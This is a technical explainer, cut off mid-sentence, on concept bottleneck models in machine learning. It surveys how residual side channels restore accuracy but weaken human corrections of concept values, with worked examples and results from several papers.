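# Residual channels in concept bottleneck models: accuracy gained and control over decisions lost

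## Concept bottlenecks and the residual channel added to them

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that makes a decision in two steps. It first predicts concepts, which are attributes that people have named, such as "black wings" or "bone spur". It then predicts a label, such as a bird species or a grade of arthritis, from those concepts alone, so a person who notices a wrong concept can overwrite it and get a new decision. This makes the design attractive in fields like medicine, where a specialist may know that a supposed bone spur is only an artifact of the X-ray.

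A concept bottleneck model can use only its named concepts, which rarely cover everything the task requires, so it tends to lose accuracy. Many designers therefore add a residual channel, a set of extra dimensions computed from the same input but without names or labels. This usually restores accuracy, but the decision can then depend on the unnamed dimensions instead of the concepts, so overwriting a concept has less effect than before. Researchers have found this trade-off in small image classifiers and, more recently, in language models.

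### The two-step model and its training

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the model its name and its usual form, but the idea is older. Computer-vision researchers were already classifying faces and animals using named attributes in 2009, though networks that predicted labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate.

In symbols, the model is

ŷ = f(g(x)).

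Here x is the input, g computes k concept values from it, and the label predictor f computes the predicted label ŷ from those values. Each training example needs an input x, a true label y and a true value for every concept. After training, the model needs only the input. Training uses two losses. The concept loss measures how far g(x) is from the true concept values, and the task loss measures how far ŷ is from y.

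Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these losses. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the input, while f separately learns to predict the label from the *true* concepts, so f never meets a predicted concept until the finished model runs. In sequential training, g comes first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

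task loss + λ × concept loss,

where the number λ sets the weight of the concepts. With λ close to zero this gives an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match any concept. With a very large λ it approaches sequential training.

On photographs of birds, an ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the test images, the joint CBM 19.9%, and the independent and sequential CBMs about 24%. On knee X-rays, all three kinds of CBM did at least as well as the ordinary network. Radiologists use the same concepts as the CBMs to assign the arthritis grade, which makes this result less surprising.

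### Corrections and correction curves

A correction, which most papers call an intervention, replaces a predicted concept value with the true one at test time and reruns the label predictor. For example, a radiologist might set "bone spur" to absent, and f would recompute the grade. Experiments rarely involve a radiologist. Instead, experimenters simulate the correction by copying the true value from the dataset's labels.

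Copying is harder when the concept unit outputs a logit and passes it to f, as in many classifiers. A logit is a number on an unbounded scale that a sigmoid function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. A concept that is certainly present has probability 1, which corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore set a corrected unit to the 95th percentile of the logits it produced across the training data if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent.

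Koh and colleagues called their rule ad hoc, but Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) still use a version of it in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. When Koh and colleagues gave f probabilities instead of logits, corrections worked better, though the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) object that inverting the sigmoid ignores how the unit's values are distributed, so the substituted number can poorly represent the values that go with the concept.

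To see how much corrections help, experimenters plot a correction curve, with the number or share of corrected concepts on the horizontal axis and task accuracy on the vertical. The left end shows the model unaided. The right end shows what the label predictor does when every named concept is true. A rising curve means that corrections improve decisions, a flat one that they make no difference, and a falling one that true information makes the model worse. (Some papers plot error instead, which turns the picture upside down.)

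On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The independent model had slightly higher error than the sequential and joint models before any corrections but ended with lower error, probably because its label predictor had learned from true concepts, which is what corrections supply. In a joint model with λ at only 0.01, error rose slightly once all the concepts were replaced with their true values.

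The order and grouping of corrections also affect the curve, so curves from different protocols are hard to compare. Koh and colleagues corrected the most useful knee concepts first but picked bird attributes at random. They also corrected related bird attributes together, since a person who names the wing colour determines both "red wing" and "black wing".

The curve measures intervenability, which is how much correcting concepts improves the model's decisions. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, treats intervenability as a practical test of whether a model uses its concepts at all. Concept accuracy alone would not show this, because a model could predict every concept accurately and still base its decision on something else.

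### When the named concepts are not enough

A set of concepts is incomplete when it leaves out information that the label depends on. The exact definition uses conditional mutual information, I(Y; X | C), which measures how much knowing the input X reduces uncertainty about the label Y once the concepts C are known. The set is incomplete if this value is above zero, since a value of zero means the concepts contain everything in the input that bears on the label.

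Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, give an example using CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, which its makers grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The superclass "large carnivores", for instance, contains bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves. If the superclasses are the named concepts and the 100 classes are the labels, a model given only the correct superclass has no basis for choosing among the five classes in it, so its accuracy is 20%.

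In the same example, identifying one of 100 equally common classes takes about 6.6 bits of information. The superclass provides about 4.3 of them. The remaining 2.3 bits are I(Y; X | C), provided that the image determines the class.

These concepts are incomplete but still useful, since blind guessing would score 1%. Zabounidis and colleagues measured the predicted 20% when they gave a plain CBM the true superclasses, and 11% when the CBM had to predict the superclasses itself.

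Most real concept sets also have gaps, though few are as clear-cut. Labelling concepts is expensive, and designers cannot foresee every attribute a task will need. Some newer methods get concepts from language and vision models instead of human annotators. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that these methods still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their concept lists are incomplete too. These methods also work only for concepts that someone can put into words and an existing model can recognise, which rules out many specialised tasks.

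### The residual channel

The remedy is to give the label predictor a second input:

ŷ = f(c, r), with c = g(x) and r = r(x).

The residual r is an m-dimensional vector that the network computes from the same input as the concepts. Only the task loss trains it, with no concept labels, so it comes to hold whatever helps predict the label. A plain CBM has m = 0. When the named concepts and the residual enter the label predictor side by side, the model is a hybrid CBM.

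On CIFAR-100, the model of Zabounidis and colleagues with a residual channel classified 60% of the images correctly before any correction, compared with 11% for the plain CBM. The residual could supply information missing from the superclass about which of its five classes the image shows.

The channel has many names. Koh and colleagues called it a "side channel". Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, write "sidechannel" as one word and list "residual" and "sidepath" as common alternatives. Espinosa Zarlenga also calls it a "bypass", and other papers refer to unsupervised or unknown concepts. The channel is unrelated to the residual connections inside a ResNet, a standard image network. A ResNet often serves as the backbone, the pretrained part whose features feed both g and r.

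The form of r also varies. In many models, r is a vector of real numbers. In one design that Debot and Marra describe, it is a switch that selects which of several learned logic rules to apply to the concepts. They count both as side channels because both carry information from the input to the decision outside the concepts. This information has no assigned human meaning, so a user can inspect the concepts and still not know why the model decided as it did.

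In 2020, when the side channel was only a suggestion for future work, Koh and colleagues warned that it would prevent clean corrections of a single concept, because the direct path from input to label might contain its own version of that concept. They suggested regularising the path, or training it against an adversary, to keep the existing concepts out of it.

### Leakage, in the concepts and in the residual

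Leakage is information in a representation beyond what it is meant to carry. It can occur in the concept units even without a residual channel. A unit for "black wings" should indicate only whether the wings are black. But its output is a continuous number, and small differences, such as between 0.81 and 0.86, can encode other information that helps f predict the species.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe a case in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. During training the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its concept values, because that lowers the task loss. A clinician who then corrects the tumour grade also alters the hidden information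 about spread, so the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two forms of leakage. In one, a predicted concept has more mutual information with the label than the true concept does. In the other, a predicted concept has more mutual information with another concept than the true concepts have with each other.

Almudévar and colleagues trace the problem to the concept loss. This loss trains each unit to encode its concept but doesn't penalize it for encoding other information, so in the worst case a unit could encode the whole input and still satisfy the loss. They write the missing requirement as I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0, which means that once the true concept C_j is known, its unit Z_j should provide no further information about the input X.

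One of their experiments used MPI3D, a set of images of objects on a robot arm, with the object's shape as the label and concepts chosen to be weak predictors of it. Models that passed only yes-or-no concept values to the label predictor got about 24% right. An ordinary CBM, with the same concepts but continuous units, got 99.9%. Nearly all of that difference must come from information that the concept units were not supposed to contain.

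A residual channel, by contrast, is meant to carry information that the concepts lack. On CIFAR-100, for example, it can separate lions from tigers. It becomes a problem when it also encodes "large carnivore", which the concepts already cover. Zabounidis and colleagues call this overlap concept-residual leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga uses "leakage" more broadly, for any task information that reaches the decision from outside the true concepts, and argues that some leakage in this sense is harmless and even necessary.

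Corrections affect the two locations differently. Overwriting a concept unit also erases anything else the unit held, which is one way a correction curve can fall. It doesn't change a separate residual, so f may keep using the residual's copy of the old, wrong concept, and the curve may stay flat.

For CBMs without a residual, Parisini and colleagues treat poor performance when concepts are corrected as a reliable sign of leakage, but warn that good performance does not rule it out.

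### The bird dataset and the trouble with its labels

Many of these experiments use the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) dataset. It contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, and the task is to name the species. Each photograph comes with 312 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape.

The attribute labels are noisy. Each came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and one worker's "red" belly could be another's "rufous". Koh and colleagues cleaned up the labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, all crows are given that label. They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species share, which left 112 attributes in 28 groups. Most later work uses this version.

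Researchers also use an incomplete version that keeps a random quarter of the groups. Its 22 attributes describe bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, breast colour, wing shape and tail pattern. The photographs and the 200 species stay the same.

Because of the majority vote, every bird of a species has the same attribute profile, whatever the photograph shows, so the full list of 112 true attributes identifies the species. Marcou and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the true attributes, without the images, and it scored 100%. An experimenter who corrects all 112 concepts is therefore in effect telling the model the answer. Koh and colleagues called their own bird results optimistic because they assumed that all birds of a species look alike and that human experts never err. They partly addressed the problem by setting attributes of hidden body parts to absent.

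Zabounidis and colleagues found that a plain CBM with per-species labels reached 99% accuracy when given the true concepts. With the original per-image labels, it reached only 37%, below the 47% it scored using its own predicted concepts. Part of that drop reflects the crowdworkers' mistakes, so 37% probably underestimates the accuracy that a careful expert's corrections could achieve, though 99% is too high an estimate.

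The incomplete version reduces the problem but does not remove it. Given the true values of its 22 attributes, the linear classifier of Marcou and colleagues named the species correctly 84.9% of the time, while an ordinary network given the photographs managed 64.8%. Even in this version, correcting an attribute can give the model information about the species that it could not easily have extracted from the image, and a steep correction curve is partly due to how the labels were made.

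## The first hybrid bottlenecks and why corrections lose force in them

Koh and colleagues only suggested a side channel. Within two years other researchers had built several, some to keep leakage out of the named concepts and some to raise accuracy.

### A free unit as a cure for leakage

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found leakage even when the concept units had never been trained on the task. In one experiment, a model had only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and was given handwritten digits that included neither. A second network, given only those two concept probabilities, classified the digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

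One remedy they tried was to add a free unit. If the missing information has its own unit, the network is less likely to encode it in the named concepts during training. The idea came from concept whitening, a 2020 technique that aligns some of a network's internal dimensions with concepts and leaves the others unassigned.

The test used three independently drawn numbers, x, y and z, and seven input features computed from them with formulas such as sin(x) + x. The concepts were whether each number was positive, and the label was whether at least two of them were. The concept for z was then withheld from two models. One had two units, for x and y, and the other had the same two units plus a free one. Each was fitted by joint training.

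The two-unit model predicted the label with an AUC of 0.999. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network given the true concepts for x and y reached an AUC of only 0.875, with 75% accuracy. (The paper puts the highest possible accuracy from two concepts at about 83%, but the correct figure is 75%. The two concepts agree and settle the label half the time, and otherwise a guess has a 50% chance of being right.) The units for x and y must therefore have leaked information about z, and each alone predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75.

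The free unit reduced this to just under 0.7, where a clean unit would score 0.5. Its own AUC for the sign of z averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 across runs, and Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that it did not reliably encode the missing concept. That average is hard to interpret, though, because nothing fixes the direction of a free unit. A unit that encodes z in reverse has an AUC near 0, which is as informative as an AUC near 1, so the free unit may have encoded z in many runs, with the direction reversed in some of them. In some runs it also held information about x and y, which already had their own units. This was an early sign that a residual can duplicate named concepts, but the experiment did not include corrections, so it doesn't show how duplication affects them.

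### Free concepts for accuracy

Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, wanted high accuracy from a small number of concept labels. They compared the free dimensions to know-how, which people use in decisions without being able to put it into words. Their model multiplies every concept, named or free, by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = θ₁(x)c₁(x) + θ₂(x)c₂(x) + … + θₙ(x)cₙ(x).

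In this model, a network computes the linear layer's weights separately for each image, rather than keeping them fixed after training. The idea comes from self-explaining neural networks, which learn concepts without labels. Debot and Marra therefore count the weights as part of the side channel, along with the free concepts. Correcting "black wings" doesn't change the weight on that concept, which the network has already computed from the image.

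Adding 144 free concepts to the 112 named ones cut the error on the CUB bird dataset from 19.9% to 17.7%, about the level Koh and colleagues had reported for an ordinary network. With only 16 free concepts the error was 18.3%, so a small residual gave most of the gain. The second dataset, BDD-OIA, has 21 named concepts, such as "traffic light is green", and contains driving scenes in which the model chooses among going forward, stopping, and turning left or right. Adding nine free concepts raised the F1 score for the actions (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, with a maximum of 1) from 0.661 to 0.704. The named concepts also became more accurate.

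In an experiment that reveals more about corrections, Sawada and Nakamura kept the total at 112 concepts but replaced randomly chosen named concepts with free ones. The hybrid's error changed only slightly, even with no named concepts left, whereas the plain CBM, which lost those concepts without replacement, became much less accurate. This is useful when labels are scarce, but it also means that the free concepts could support nearly the same accuracy on their own, so the label predictor did not need to rely heavily on the named concepts when it had them.

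Sawada and Nakamura checked whether the free concepts resembled the named ones. They correlated each true concept with the single unit that matched it best, and the correlation fell as the number of named concepts decreased, which suggested little overlap. This check would miss a concept spread over several units. They did not test corrections.

### The 2022 baseline

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, did test them. Their concept embedding model gives each named concept two vectors, and a correction switches from one to the other. For a fair comparison, they built a very simple hybrid of the same size, with a single linear layer as its label predictor.

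A concept embedding model with k concepts and vectors of length m passes km numbers to the label predictor. To match this width, the hybrid had k named units and k(m − 1) free ones. With m = 16, it had 1,680 free units in addition to the 112 for bird concepts.

The table gives task accuracy in percent for four of their tasks. The plain CBM in it passes concept probabilities to the label predictor.

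| Task | Ordinary network | Plain CBM | Hybrid CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.2 | 96.7 |
| CelebA faces | 26.8 | 25.1 | 30.2 |
| CUB birds, 112 concepts | 73.4 | 73.0 | 70.7 |

The hybrid beat the plain CBM on XOR, Dot and CelebA. In XOR, the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is true. The concepts determine the label, but no linear layer can compute it from them, so the residual has to supply the combination. In Dot, the label indicates whether two random vectors point in roughly the same direction, but the concepts compare each vector only with a fixed reference vector. The CelebA task has 256 classes made from eight yes-or-no facial attributes, only six of which are named concepts.

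The hybrid model gained no accuracy on the bird dataset, where the concepts are complete, and its accuracy varied a lot between runs. The same design scored 77% when trained with only 28 of the bird concepts and fewer free dimensions. Removing most of the named concepts did not visibly reduce accuracy, much as Sawada and Nakamura had found.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then corrected randomly chosen concepts on the bird and face datasets. The hybrid's accuracy barely improved, and after several corrections it had fallen behind the plain CBM. Passing logits instead of probabilities made no difference. Deliberately setting concepts to wrong values quickly reduced the plain CBM's accuracy but had little effect on the hybrid's. The hybrid predicted its concepts about as accurately as the other models did, but its label predictor made little use of them.

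Later results make the picture less absolute. In 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga tested a hybrid with 500 free dimensions. On the incomplete bird dataset, corrections did not help it. On the complete one they did, though less than they helped a CBM whose label predictor had learned from true concepts. The 2022 hybrid had stayed nearly flat even with complete concepts, but it had more than three times as many free dimensions and a different backbone, so the two experiments don't show which difference mattered. (A later comparison of 20 and 500 dimensions suggests that size plays a part.)

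### How a correction loses its effect

Only the task loss trains the residual. If black wings help to identify a species, encoding them in the residual lowers the task loss, especially early in training, when the named unit is still inaccurate. Neither the task loss nor the concept loss penalizes this duplication. The residual can even encode the species directly. Debot and Marra describe the extreme case, in which one residual neuron encodes the label and the linear layer uses only that neuron.

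The label predictor now receives the same information several times. Its output is the same however the weight is divided among the copies, so the division depends on the training method rather than the training data. Gradient descent changes the weights on identical inputs by identical amounts. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, is smaller for several small weights than for one large weight with the same total. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used both, so the weight tends to spread over the copies, and a correction edits only one of them.

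A small made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the label equals one binary concept, and that m residual dimensions copy the model's prediction of it, ĉ, exactly. A linear label predictor computes the score

s = w₀ĉ + w₁r₁ + … + wₘrₘ, where every rᵢ = ĉ,

and answers 1 if s is above 0.5. If the predictions are right on the training data, any weights that add up to 1 fit the labels perfectly. The solution with the smallest sum of squares gives every input the same weight, 1/(m + 1).

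Suppose the concept is present in a new image but the model misses it, so the prediction, the copies and the score are all 0. A person then corrects the concept to 1. Without a residual, the score would rise to 1. With one, it rises only to 1/(m + 1), because the network computed the copies from the image and they stay at 0. One copy leaves the score exactly on the threshold of 0.5, and two or more leave it below. With m = 4, the score is 0.2 and the model gives the same wrong answer.

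The size of the copies matters as well as their number. A named unit that outputs a probability can't exceed 1, but the free units in the 2022 hybrid had no upper limit. If one residual dimension copies the concept at *a* times its size, the smallest-norm solution gives the named concept a weight of 1/(1 + *a*²). One copy at three times the size reduces a correction to a tenth of its full effect, as nine copies of normal size would.

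In the example, the model's unaided accuracy and the accuracy of the named concept are the same for every m, so the problem becomes visible only when someone makes a correction.

Real copies are inexact and real labels depend on many concepts, so measured values are unlikely to equal exactly 1/(m + 1). But in trained models, weight does move away from the named concepts. Debot and Marra inspected a linear label predictor that classified faces as young or not, and found many of its largest weights on residual neurons. Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each bird species. Two CBMs without a residual, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45 of the five on average, while a jointly trained hybrid shared only 2.01 with such a CBM.

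These weights do not show whether the residual copies the named concepts or holds information they lack. Large weights would be reasonable in the second case. Later experiments looked for copying more directly by swapping residuals between inputs.

### A side channel that kept corrections useful

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez reported a much better result in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). They started from a "hard" CBM, whose label predictor accepts only yes-or-no concepts. Such a model resists leakage but is usually less accurate. They attributed the lower accuracy to incomplete concepts and to predicting each concept separately, which prevents a model from representing that fur and scales rarely occur together.

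For the missing information they added L latent concepts, written z, each of which is 0 or 1 and has no label. They used 100 of them for the birds and 20 for a set of hospital records, because more brought no significant gain. Training maximises

log p(c | x) + log E[p(y | c, z)], with z drawn from p(z | x).

The left-hand term trains the concept predictor. The right-hand term trains the label predictor and the latent concepts together, using the *true* concept vector c from the dataset. Gradients can't pass through a random draw of zeros and ones, so Havasi and colleagues estimated them with REINFORCE, a method that makes draws more likely when they lead to good predictions. The trained model draws 200 sets of concepts for each input and averages the resulting label probabilities.

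Their concept predictor is autoregressive, which means that it predicts the concepts in a fixed order and uses the earlier ones as input for the later ones. Once it has drawn "fur", it can make "scales" unlikely. A corrected concept should also affect the concepts before it in the order, so the model fixes the corrected concept at its true value and weights each draw by how probable that value was, given the input and the earlier concepts in the draw. Draws that fit badly with the correction count for little, so one correction can revise several other concepts.

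This autoregressive predictor did well even without the latent concepts. With the full set of 112 bird concepts, it predicted every concept correctly for 81.4% of the images, compared with 68.0% for a hard CBM that predicted them separately. Its species accuracy was 81.7%, one point below the best jointly trained CBM with continuous concepts. Correcting concepts made that joint model worse but improved the autoregressive one.

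The hospital records come from MIMIC-III, a database of real patients. The task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which staff use to judge how abnormal a patient's vital signs are. Each of the 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", added between one and three points. Here the autoregressive model got 48.5% of the scores right, slightly more than any other model.

Havasi and colleagues then trained models on only some of the concept groups. With the latent concepts switched on, accuracy matched that of a jointly trained CBM, which makes up for missing concepts by leaking. In concept-only mode, accuracy fell back to that of a model without a side channel. Corrections still worked in these experiments, despite Koh and colleagues' warning about side channels. On the hospital data, the correction curves for incomplete concept sets exactly matched the curve for the complete set.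 On the bird data, corrections were less effective with one or two concept groups but soon caught up.

They also proposed a completeness score, the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

To estimate it, they trained a small network to guess z from the concepts, and compared the model's predictions using these guesses with those using the real z. A score of 1 means that the concept set is complete. Debot and Marra object that this does not measure how much a model relies on its side channel. The made-up example above supports their objection. Its residual contains only copies of the concept, so C is 1, but with four copies a correction has only a fifth of the effect it should have.

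### What differed

The most important difference is probably that the training objective includes the true concepts. In the made-up example, suppose the label predictor learns from the true concept while the residual still copies the prediction. One training image in which the model misses the concept is then enough to determine the weights. For that image, the true concept is 1, the copies are 0 and the label is 1, so a perfect fit requires w₀ = 1, and the smallest-norm solution gives the copies no weight. When the label predictor learns from predicted concepts instead, the named unit matches its copies even when the prediction is wrong, so no training image can separate their weights. Espinosa Zarlenga also credits this kind of training for how well corrections work in the model of Havasi and colleagues, and later work used it to repair ordinary hybrids.

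However, if the concept predictor makes no mistakes on the training images, the true concept and its copies stay identical, and the weight can still spread across them. A large network trained on a small dataset could reach that accuracy.

In the hospital data, the residual could not have copied all the information in the true concepts, because no network could compute some of it from the input. Havasi and colleagues created the concept labels themselves, drawing them at random with probabilities that depended on the vital signs, to imitate medical conditions that the records leave out. They then derived the score from the labels, so a label predictor trained on the true concepts could predict it better by using them. Similarly, the attribute labels for the birds can describe a belly that the photograph doesn't show. These conditions favour corrections, and a residual would compete more strongly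 with the concepts in a task where the input reveals everything about them.

The size of the channel probably explains less than it seems to. A hundred yes-or-no values hold far less than 1,680 continuous ones, but eight are enough to distinguish 200 species, though REINFORCE's noisy gradients may have kept the latent concepts from learning to do so. The autoregressive predictor also helped, because correcting one concept revises related ones, which has more effect than changing a single input.

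Havasi and colleagues made all these changes in one model. They did not compare it with a jointly trained hybrid that had continuous free dimensions, so their experiments can't show how much each change contributed.

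## A residual predictor added to a frozen network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, fit the concept part of the model first, freeze it, and then add a residual. The versions with and without the residual therefore have the same concepts with the same weights, which makes it easier to see what the residual alone does to corrections.

### Building the model

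A post-hoc CBM (PCBM) starts from a network that someone has already trained. Its frozen backbone turns an input x into a vector of features, h(x). For each concept, Yuksekgonul and colleagues take 50 images that show it and 50 that don't, and fit a linear boundary between the two groups of feature vectors. The vector vᵢ perpendicular to that boundary is the concept's direction, and the concept's value is

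cᵢ = ⟨h(x), vᵢ⟩ / ‖vᵢ‖²,

which measures how far the features extend in that direction. The example images can come from another dataset, so the task's own training images need no concept labels. Where there are no example images, CLIP, a model that maps pictures and text into a shared space, can turn a word like "stripes" into a direction.

A linear label predictor then learns one weight per concept for each class, under a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. In the hybrid version, PCBM-h, a residual predictor r adds its own output to the score:

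s(x) = w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ + b + r(h(x)).

The residual predictor is also linear, but it uses all the features. Training minimises the task loss of the whole sum while the directions vᵢ, the weights wᵢ and the constant b stay fixed, so r learns to correct the concept part's errors. Removing r restores the original PCBM, so concept-only mode is exact. The residual in PCBM-h bypasses the label predictor instead of entering it beside the concepts, so PCBM-h is not a hybrid CBM in the sense used so far, despite its name.

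The table compares the original network with both versions. It gives accuracy for the CIFAR and bird datasets, AUC for the two skin-lesion datasets, and mean average precision (a ranking measure with a maximum of 1) for COCO-Stuff. The COCO-Stuff task is to recognise 20 objects that often appear alongside particular other objects.

| Dataset | Named concepts | Original network | PCBM | PCBM-h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
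| CIFAR-10 | 170 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 170 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff | 170 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB birds | 112 | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 skin lesions | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC skin lesions | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The residual recovers between 76% and 94% of the performance the bottleneck loses. The loss is largest on CIFAR-100, because the available concepts are too coarse for its 100 classes. With 527 concepts taken from CLIP's text encoder, the PCBM reached an accuracy of 0.600 on that dataset and PCBM-h reached 0.691.

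This recovery is weak evidence about the concepts, because everything in PCBM-h is linear. The concept part and the residual are both weighted sums of the features. Whatever the concept part computes, r can be set so that the total equals any linear classifier on the raw features, including the best one. PCBM-h can therefore match that classifier even if its concepts are useless. In practice, training does not always find this setting. In 2024, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried the method on audio. On ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds, the original model scored 0.670, and a PCBM with text-derived concepts scored 0.280 both with and without the residual.

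Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked whether the residual overrides the concepts. On the CIFAR datasets, the residual mostly changed predictions that the PCBM had made with low confidence, and the changes fixed mistakes. They warned, however, that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, and suggested that later work limit it. They checked only predictions made without human correction, and a residual that improves those can still interfere with a correction.

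### What addition does to a correction

Suppose a person changes concept i from cᵢ to cᵢ′. The features stay the same, so r(h(x)) does too, and it drops out of the difference between the new score and the old one:

s′ − s = wᵢ(cᵢ′ − cᵢ).

Correcting a concept changes the score by the same amount with or without the residual. With several classes, the correction changes the gap between the scores of classes A and B by the change in the concept times the difference between the two classes' weights on it, regardless of the residual.

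A correction can still leave the decision unchanged. Suppose a model answers yes if its score is above zero and no otherwise. The concept part contributes −1, and a correction adds 2. Without a residual, the correction raises the score from −1 to 1, and the answer changes to yes. If the residual contributes −3, the correction raises the score from −4 to −2, and the answer remains no.

The residual can also help a correction change the decision. If the concept part gives −3, a correction worth 2 only raises the score to −1, but with a residual of 1.5 the same correction raises it from −1.5 to 0.5, which crosses the threshold of 0. Whether corrections change more or fewer decisions overall depends on how often the residual moves scores closer to the threshold rather than further away.

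Fixing the weights first prevents the splitting that occurs in jointly trained hybrids, where part of a concept's weight shifts to copies of it, but it doesn't keep copies out of the residual. Each cᵢ is a linear function of the features, so r can contain a multiple of it. The sparsity penalty makes this more likely because it shrinks the concept weights below the values that best fit the data. If the best weight for a concept is 3 and the penalty shrinks it to 2, the residual can supply the missing 1 from the features. Correcting the concept then has two thirds of the effect it would have with the full weight of 3.

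### Editing the weights

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested edits, which change a concept's weight and so affect every decision the model makes, but not corrections of single inputs. Their experiment used MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what else is in the picture. In one of ten scenarios, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, while the test photographs of tables did not. The edit set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. A second version also scaled up the remaining positive weights to compensate.

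| | Unedited | Weight removed | Removed and rescaled | Fine-tuned on test-like images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 |
| PCBM-h | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.713 | 0.861 |

The better edit gained 0.093 for the PCBM and 0.058 for PCBM-h. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the difference to information about the dog that remains in the residual. This fits the arithmetic above, since the edit changes the concept part identically in both models but doesn't change r, which was trained on tables with dogs.

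The evidence is thin, though. The PCBM gained more in six scenarios, PCBM-h gained more in three, and neither gained anything in one. Most of the accuracies are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that they cover only the class whose surroundings changed, with 50 test images per scenario. If so, the gap between the average gains is less than two images per scenario. About two thirds of each gain came from the rescaling, which raises the score of that class and may simply have made the model choose it more often.

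In a second experiment, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers chose which concepts to remove, without seeing the model's accuracy. They took about 34 seconds per scenario and raised accuracy by 0.099 for the PCBM and 0.094 for PCBM-h, so the residual made almost no difference to the gain. Both models used concepts from CLIP, and models with those concepts had come closer to the original network's accuracy in the earlier tests. The residual therefore had less accuracy to recover, and it may also have held less information about the dog.

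Midavaine and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of editing. Removing the unwanted concept in the MetaShift scenarios raised the PCBM's accuracy by 0.0002, and removing the concepts chosen by human participants lowered it by 0.089, slightly more than random removal did. Their unedited PCBM scored 0.864 on MetaShift, far above the 0.656 in the original experiment, so they may have averaged over all five classes. If so, a gain of 0.093 on one class should still have raised the average by nearly 0.02, unless the edit made the other classes worse.

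An edit can also fail in a model without a residual. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) points out that the remaining concepts may partly encode the removed one, and that a model that relied heavily on the removed concept may perform poorly without it. The paper proposes retraining the model after the removal, using the model's own values for the unwanted concepts to steer it towards others.

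### A formal measure of intervenability

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested corrections of single inputs directly. They also gave intervenability a formal definition:

E[ L(ŷ, y) − L(ŷ′, y) ].

Here L is the task loss, y the true label, ŷ the unaided prediction and ŷ′ the prediction after a correction. The average is over the data and a chosen distribution of corrections, which represents an assumption about how people intervene. For example, they might correct concepts at random or start with those whose predictions are least certain. A positive value means that corrections reduce the loss on average.

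This measure can disagree with a correction curve based on accuracy. In the example with the score of −1, suppose the true answer is yes and L is the cross-entropy loss. Without the residual, the correction lowers the loss from 1.31 to 0.31, a gain of 1. With the residual of −3, it lowers the loss from 4.02 to 2.13, a gain of 1.89. The model with the residual gets the higher intervenability score even though its answer is still wrong, because a confidently wrong model starts with a higher loss, which a correction can reduce by more.

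Laguna and colleagues added a linear residual to their own version of the PCBM and plotted correction curves for both models, using AUC and a related ranking measure instead of accuracy. The residual slightly improved predictions and had no significant effect on the steepness of the curves. This is roughly what one would expect, since a correction moves the score equally far in both models. But they had deliberately chosen datasets on which the PCBM already responded poorly to corrections, so the residual could not have reduced the benefit of corrections by much. On artificial data with an incomplete concept set, corrections made the PCBM worse, and adding the residual did not fix this. On chest X-rays, corrections helped slightly, did nothing or did harm, with or without the residual.

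Their alternative does away with the separate bottleneck. They take an ordinary network, pick a middle layer with activations z, and train a probe q, a small classifier that reads the concepts from z. To make a correction to concept values c′, they search for new activations z′ that minimise

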